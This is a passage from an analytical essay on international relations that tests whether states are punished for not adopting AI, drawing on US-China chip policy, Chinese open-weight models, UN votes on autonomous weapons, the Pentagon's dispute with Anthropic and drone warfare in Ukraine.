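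Governments struggle to agree because they hide their strength from one another and nobody can enforce their promises. Assadi notes that they have sometimes agreed anyway, as when they limited the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. But those chemicals had substitutes and did not help anyone win a war.

Rivals racing to build very powerful AI might have more reason to reach an agreement than rivals in an ordinary arms race. A state that lost control of such a system would endanger itself as well as everyone else, so winning might be worth less than it seems. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses game theory to model a race toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can perform any intellectual task people can. When Root adds risks that build up over time, including misuse and systems that don't do what their developers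 intended, he finds that they could create conditions for cooperation. But rivals have to believe in these risks at the same time, because if only one of them does, it may hold back alone.

Hendrycks and colleagues put more trust in threats. They expect states to deter one another from seeking an AI monopoly by threatening to sabotage any project that comes close, through anything from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centers. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the position of the AI superpowers. If this deterrence works, a great power could forgo superintelligence (AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks) and still be safe, because it could stop anyone else from building it.

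This reverses Waltz's argument, since the state that races ahead may be the one that suffers. But only a few states could carry out the threat of sabotage. They would need excellent intelligence about their rivals' projects and probably advanced AI for the cyberattacks, so a state that kept AI out of its armed forces might lose the ability to make the threat. Sabotage is also poorly suited to preventing slow decline, because a rival whose economy grows 3% faster every year never presents an obvious moment to attack.

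A threatened state can also look for countermeasures. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) advises the United States to concentrate on making its AI ecosystem more resilient and developing ways to counter whatever military abilities AI gives its adversaries, rather than on winning the AI race or slowing it. A state without frontier systems could try something similar, much as the Soviet Union countered American aircraft carriers with submarines and missiles. It would have to develop counters at least as fast as its rivals developed new weapons, which would be hard without AI.

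### If one state pulls far ahead

*How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025) describes eight scenarios in which the outcome depends heavily on how many actors develop AGI. Pavel and colleagues reviewed earlier research, interviewed 26 people and chose the scenarios for their potential impact, not their likelihood. In some scenarios, the United States or its adversaries gain power. In others, both lose it, and in two, development halts. None centers on a single country that holds back while the rest continue, which is the case Waltz's argument addresses.

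Scenarios in which one country gains a commanding lead are the hardest to fit into that argument. Assadi imagines a burst of growth that raises a country's share of world output from about 15% to 95%, which would take 29 years at a relative growth rate of 16% a year. Milner and Solstad found that countries adopt technology more slowly when power is more concentrated, so such a lead should reduce the pressure on other countries to keep up. Their estimates can't show by how much, because the lead would be far more extreme than anything in their data.

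The other countries would be under less pressure to copy the leader, but they would not be safe. They would adopt AI if it made them richer, but it would no longer protect them, because the leader could overpower countries that had copied it as easily as those that had not. Their fate would depend on what the leader wanted, and Waltz's argument would give no reason to expect countries that had not adopted AI to fare worse than the rest.

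## How governments have behaved toward AI so far

No major government has forgone advanced AI altogether, so no one can measure what a state loses by doing so. But governments have been reacting to one another's AI programs for about a decade. Their decisions about what to build, buy, refuse and vote against are evidence of whether, and why, states copy their rivals.

### The United States and China

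In July 2017 China's government announced a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. It called AI a new focus of international competition and noted that the major developed countries had already made it a national priority. In a defense white paper two years later, it wrote that the United States was seeking absolute military superiority through new technology and that China's forces lagged far behind the world's best.

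American officials have also cited China to justify their programs. In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, the deputy defense secretary, announced Replicator, a program to field thousands of cheap autonomous drones and boats within two years. She said it would help overcome China's advantage in ships, missiles and people. After two years, the armed forces had received hundreds of them.

Both governments cited a rival's strength as their reason, as a neorealist would expect. China was trying to catch up with a leader, which is emulation. The United States was trying to offset China's advantage in numbers with something different. Taliaferro's version of the theory allows for this response, while Waltz's barely addresses it.

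The contest over frontier models looks less like Waltz's market, because the United States, which leads, has tried to stop China from copying it. Since October 2022 it has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, though not consistently. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell a powerful chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers if the US government got 25% of the proceeds. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the government was tightening its restrictions again by November 2026. Supporters argued that the sales would keep Chinese companies dependent on American hardware. Even so, a government certain that China's AI threatened its survival would hardly have let China buy better chips in return for a share of the revenue.

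In 2025 Chinese regulators told companies to avoid certain Nvidia chips, although Chinese manufacturers couldn't make enough good substitutes. This is a rare case of a government declining AI technology that it could afford. Security explains the decision well, since a country that relies on its main rival for chips can be cut off in a crisis. China accepted slower progress for a while to depend less on the United States later.

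The two governments have also begun to discuss limits. In September 2026 they agreed to create a channel for handling AI-related incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). After the leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). They give up little by making this promise, because neither government can check what happens inside the other's command posts.

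### Chinese models in American companies

American lawmakers now want to copy a Chinese practice. China's leading developers have released many open-weight models, whose numerical settings anyone can download, run and adapt. On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairmen of two House committees published an investigation into how American companies use these models. It found that the models were spreading because they were cheap, easy to customize and nearly as good as the best models, and that the United States had no competitive alternative (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). Its first group of recommendations is headed "Build the American Alternative." A bill to promote American open-source models had advanced in Congress in September, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

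This is emulation in the strict sense. The legislators mostly feared losing influence and becoming dependent, which are the milder punishments in Waltz's argument.

The investigation also contains some of the best evidence of how quickly AI reaches people who did not build it. Airbnb uses customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen models to help handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash, a delivery company, has deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Neither company has paid the developers anything. DoorDash's running costs therefore come to at least $125,000, a trivial sum for a large company, whereas China spent billions of dollars trying to match American jet engines.

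The chairmen compare these models to the network equipment that American carriers bought from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports their warning that removing the models later would take years and cost taxpayers billions. DoorDash thinks it would need only six months to replace one model embedded in a larger system. A downloaded model also keeps working if its developer stops cooperating, though its users would lose access to improvements. Hidden flaws are a better reason for concern, because ordinary tests may not reveal them.

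The chairmen also say that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Developers can extract capabilities by training a new model on a stronger model's answers, which is far easier than reverse-engineering a stealth fighter. The chairmen have a political interest in playing down Chinese achievements. If they are broadly right, though, Chinese developers can follow the leaders closely and cheaply but may find it harder to overtake them, because this method requires a stronger model to learn from.

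This evidence gives states a reason to wait before building their own frontier models. The reason is weaker for a poor country, which may not be able to rent computing power as easily as Airbnb and DoorDash can in the United States.

### What middle powers have chosen

Most middle powers have combined building, buying and regulating. South Korea, which has a hostile nuclear-armed neighbor, chose five teams in 2025 to develop national AI models, but it relies on American chips to train them. The United Arab Emirates built its own Falcon models and then agreed to host a huge data center complex that uses American hardware. Its leading AI company, G42, had already removed Chinese equipment to keep its access to American technology, so buying from the United States left the Emirates less free to deal with China.

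India approved an AI program in 2024 with a budget of about $1.25 billion over five years. In 2025 the largest American technology companies together spent roughly that much on data centers and other equipment every day or two. India can't match the leading AI developers on such a budget, but it can subsidize computing for researchers and support models that work well in Indian languages. Both may be worthwhile even if neither narrows India's gap with China.

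The European Union is the best-known AI regulator. Its AI Act of 2024 restricts some uses and imposes duties on developers, but it exempts systems used only for military, defense or national security purposes. European governments were willing to limit AI in hiring and policing, but not in their armies. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying some of the strictest rules, partly because it feared they would make European companies less competitive. Economic competition has therefore put some pressure on the EU, even though its civilian rules do not expose it to military punishment.

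Some governments have copied the form of an AI program without much of its substance. Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that whoever led in AI would rule the world, and Russia adopted a national strategy in 2019, but Russia's best-known general models remain far behind the best American and Chinese ones. The pursuit of prestige may explain some of the gap between words and results. A lack of capacity also explains some of it, since sanctions limited Russia's supply of chips and many of its engineers left after the invasion of Ukraine. Russia has worked much harder on drones that can find their targets without a pilot, because its army needs them now.

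Mauritius has no standing army and no military rival, yet it published an AI strategy in 2018. It may have wanted economic growth or to look modern, but fear of invasion cannot explain the strategy. Counting national AI strategies is therefore a poor way to tell whether states copy one another for security.

### Votes on autonomous weapons

If Waltz is right about exposure, states in danger should be the least willing to restrict autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person approving each strike. A government that expects to need a weapon has good reason to keep it legal. Votes in the UN General Assembly are a rough test, since they show which governments are comfortable moving toward limits, even though the resolutions aren't binding. Human Rights Watch (2024) lists the states that opposed the 2024 resolution or abstained, and the United Nations' *General Assembly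 Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* gives the results for 2025.

| Subject and year | For | Against | Abstained | Nuclear-armed states against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | North Korea, Russia |
| Autonomous weapons, 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| Military AI in general, 2025 | 167 | 5 | 5 | Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
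| AI in nuclear command, 2025 | 118 | 9 | 44 | France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United Kingdom, United States |

The 2024 abstentions fit Waltz's expectation quite well. They included Ukraine, Poland, Romania, the three Baltic states, India and Israel. The following year, Poland and the Baltic states decided to leave the landmine treaty. But Finland and Norway, which also border Russia, did not abstain. By 2025 Poland was the only one of the six eastern European states still abstaining, although Russia was no less dangerous. The wording may explain the change. The 2025 text did not order further consultations, so governments could support it without committing themselves to much. Stop Killer Robots criticized this omission in *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025).

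Domestic politics explains the change in American votes on military AI much better than competition does. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the United States supported a resolution on military AI in 2024 and opposed a similar one in 2025. The American delegation objected that the text could lead to centralized global control of a critical technology. China's position had hardly changed in that year, but the United States had a new president. However, Waltz never claimed to explain individual votes, and American military AI programs continued under both presidents.

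Six of the nine nuclear-armed states opposed a resolution demanding human control over nuclear command systems. Their opposition does not show that they want machines to launch their missiles. The United States, Britain and France had promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions. The resolution also included the goal of eliminating nuclear weapons, which these governments probably did not welcome.

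Governments had more at stake in Geneva in November 2026, when the 128 parties to a treaty on conventional weapons discussed whether to negotiate binding rules. The Associated Press's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) lists seven countries that proposed negotiations: Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. None expects an invasion soon. Panama has no army, New Zealand is remote, and Belgium belongs to NATO. These governments could give up autonomous weapons at little risk, but they asked for a treaty that would bind their potential enemies too, which is much safer than forgoing the weapons alone.

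About 100 countries supported binding rules on autonomous weapons at UN talks, while the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed, according to The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. Decisions required consensus. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the last night from a treaty supporter's viewpoint. At about 2 a.m., delegates were considering a text that would have them "negotiate" an instrument containing prohibitions. Russia objected, and by 3:30 the prohibitions were gone and "negotiate" had become "elaborate." The parties agreed to continue the talks until 2028, without committing to a binding result.

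In the talks on autonomous weapons, too, the danger a state faced did not neatly predict its position. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), a summary of reporting by the Guardian, lists Ukraine, China and Iran among the countries willing to accept a new protocol. South Korea, Japan, Turkey, Britain, France and Germany wanted a nonbinding agreement. Ukraine is in far more danger than France, so its position fits Waltz's theory poorly, though it may have expected Russia to block any treaty. China may also have been giving up little, since few generals would want the weapons it considered unacceptable. Its 2022 definition covered only weapons that were impossible to stop once started and that met several other conditions.

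### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Private companies build the most capable American AI models, so a supplier can prohibit uses that the armed forces have not ruled out. Early in 2026 the Pentagon was renegotiating its contract with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to Venable's *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026), the talks centered on two uses that Anthropic would not permit: mass surveillance of Americans and autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set a deadline, and Anthropic let it pass.

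The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, the first time it had done so to an American company, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic at Risk of Huawei-Like Ban After Pentagon Punishment* (2026) points out that the government had previously reserved this penalty for companies, such as Huawei, from hostile countries. President Trump also ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology.

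The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and the company sued in two courts, with different results. At first a federal court suspended the narrower designation while the broader one stayed in effect, according to A&O Shearman's *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues*. In August a California court found the narrower designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In September an appeals court upheld the broader one by two votes to one, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026).

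A neorealist can easily explain the Pentagon's side. A state that has to protect itself will not want a company deciding what its army may do in war. Hegseth had written in a January 2026 memorandum that the risks of moving too slowly on AI outweighed the risks of imperfect alignment, meaning AI systems that don't reliably do what people intend. But the Pentagon also said it had no interest in either of the disputed uses. It wanted to keep its options open, which is a much weaker sign of competitive pressure than a plan to build such weapons.

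The severity of the response is harder to explain by competition with foreign rivals. If the government had wanted only the best AI for its forces, it could have kept using Claude for everything Anthropic allowed and bought other models for the rest. Instead it tried to cut off one of the world's leading developers from government business. It could risk this because OpenAI and other American companies were willing to supply the Pentagon. The California ruling suggests that officials also wanted to punish a critic.

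By November the president had agreed with Xi that humans should always be involved in military AI decisions, which is close to what Anthropic had wanted for weapons. Unlike a contract with Anthropic, which a court could have enforced, the understanding with China leaves the United States free to change its policy.

### Has anyone lost a war for lack of AI?

All this activity shows that many leaders believe their countries would suffer if they fell behind, but leaders can be wrong. In 1960 John F. Kennedy campaigned on a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favor. By late 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the Soviet Union had only a handful of long-range missiles ready to fire. The United States still deployed 1,000 new Minuteman missiles, and someone who studied only that buildup would have wrongly concluded that the gap was real.

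A few years is also too short for much punishment to appear. Suppose a country had adopted AI everywhere four years ago and its strength had since grown 3% a year faster than that of a rival that used none. It would be only about 13% stronger than the rival, too little for anyone to notice in a border dispute. If the difference in growth were 16% a year, it would be more than 80% stronger, but even a lead that large would not necessarily cause a war so soon.

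The most direct evidence of punishment would come from a war in which one side had much more AI than the other. According to Bot Mutiny, Israel and the United States have used AI-enabled targeting systems for tens of thousands of strikes in Gaza and Iran, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran. Such systems help officers choose targets faster, which matters only if they have enough aircraft and bombs to attack them. Israel and the United States had far more of both than their enemies, and in 1991 an American-led coalition defeated Iraq in six weeks without any comparable AI. Nobody can therefore tell from the recent wars how much having less AI hurt Hamas or Iran. Iran's weakness in AI also didn't leave it powerless, since Trump and Xi were still discussing in November how to return oil shipments through the Strait of Hormuz to normal.

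Russia and Ukraine are a better comparison because they are more evenly matched. Both have fitted some drones with software that keeps them flying toward a target after jamming has cut off the pilot. Fully independent attacks still seem uncommon. According to the Associated Press, activists say that drones able to strike on their own have appeared in some conflicts but not widely. From 2024 Russia also used a simpler solution to jamming, large numbers of drones controlled through a thin fiber-optic cable, and Ukraine soon built its own. Each side copies the other within months, as Waltz would expect of two states at war, so neither has much time to suffer for lacking a particular device.

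An army without AI can also make up for some of the difference by using more drones. If guidance software raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 20% to 60%, an army without it would need three times as many drones to score the same number of hits. Russia, with over three times Ukraine's population and a much larger economy, could keep supplying the extra drones for longer. Ukraine would probably lose more by going without AI, because it has fewer drones, soldiers and factories to spare.
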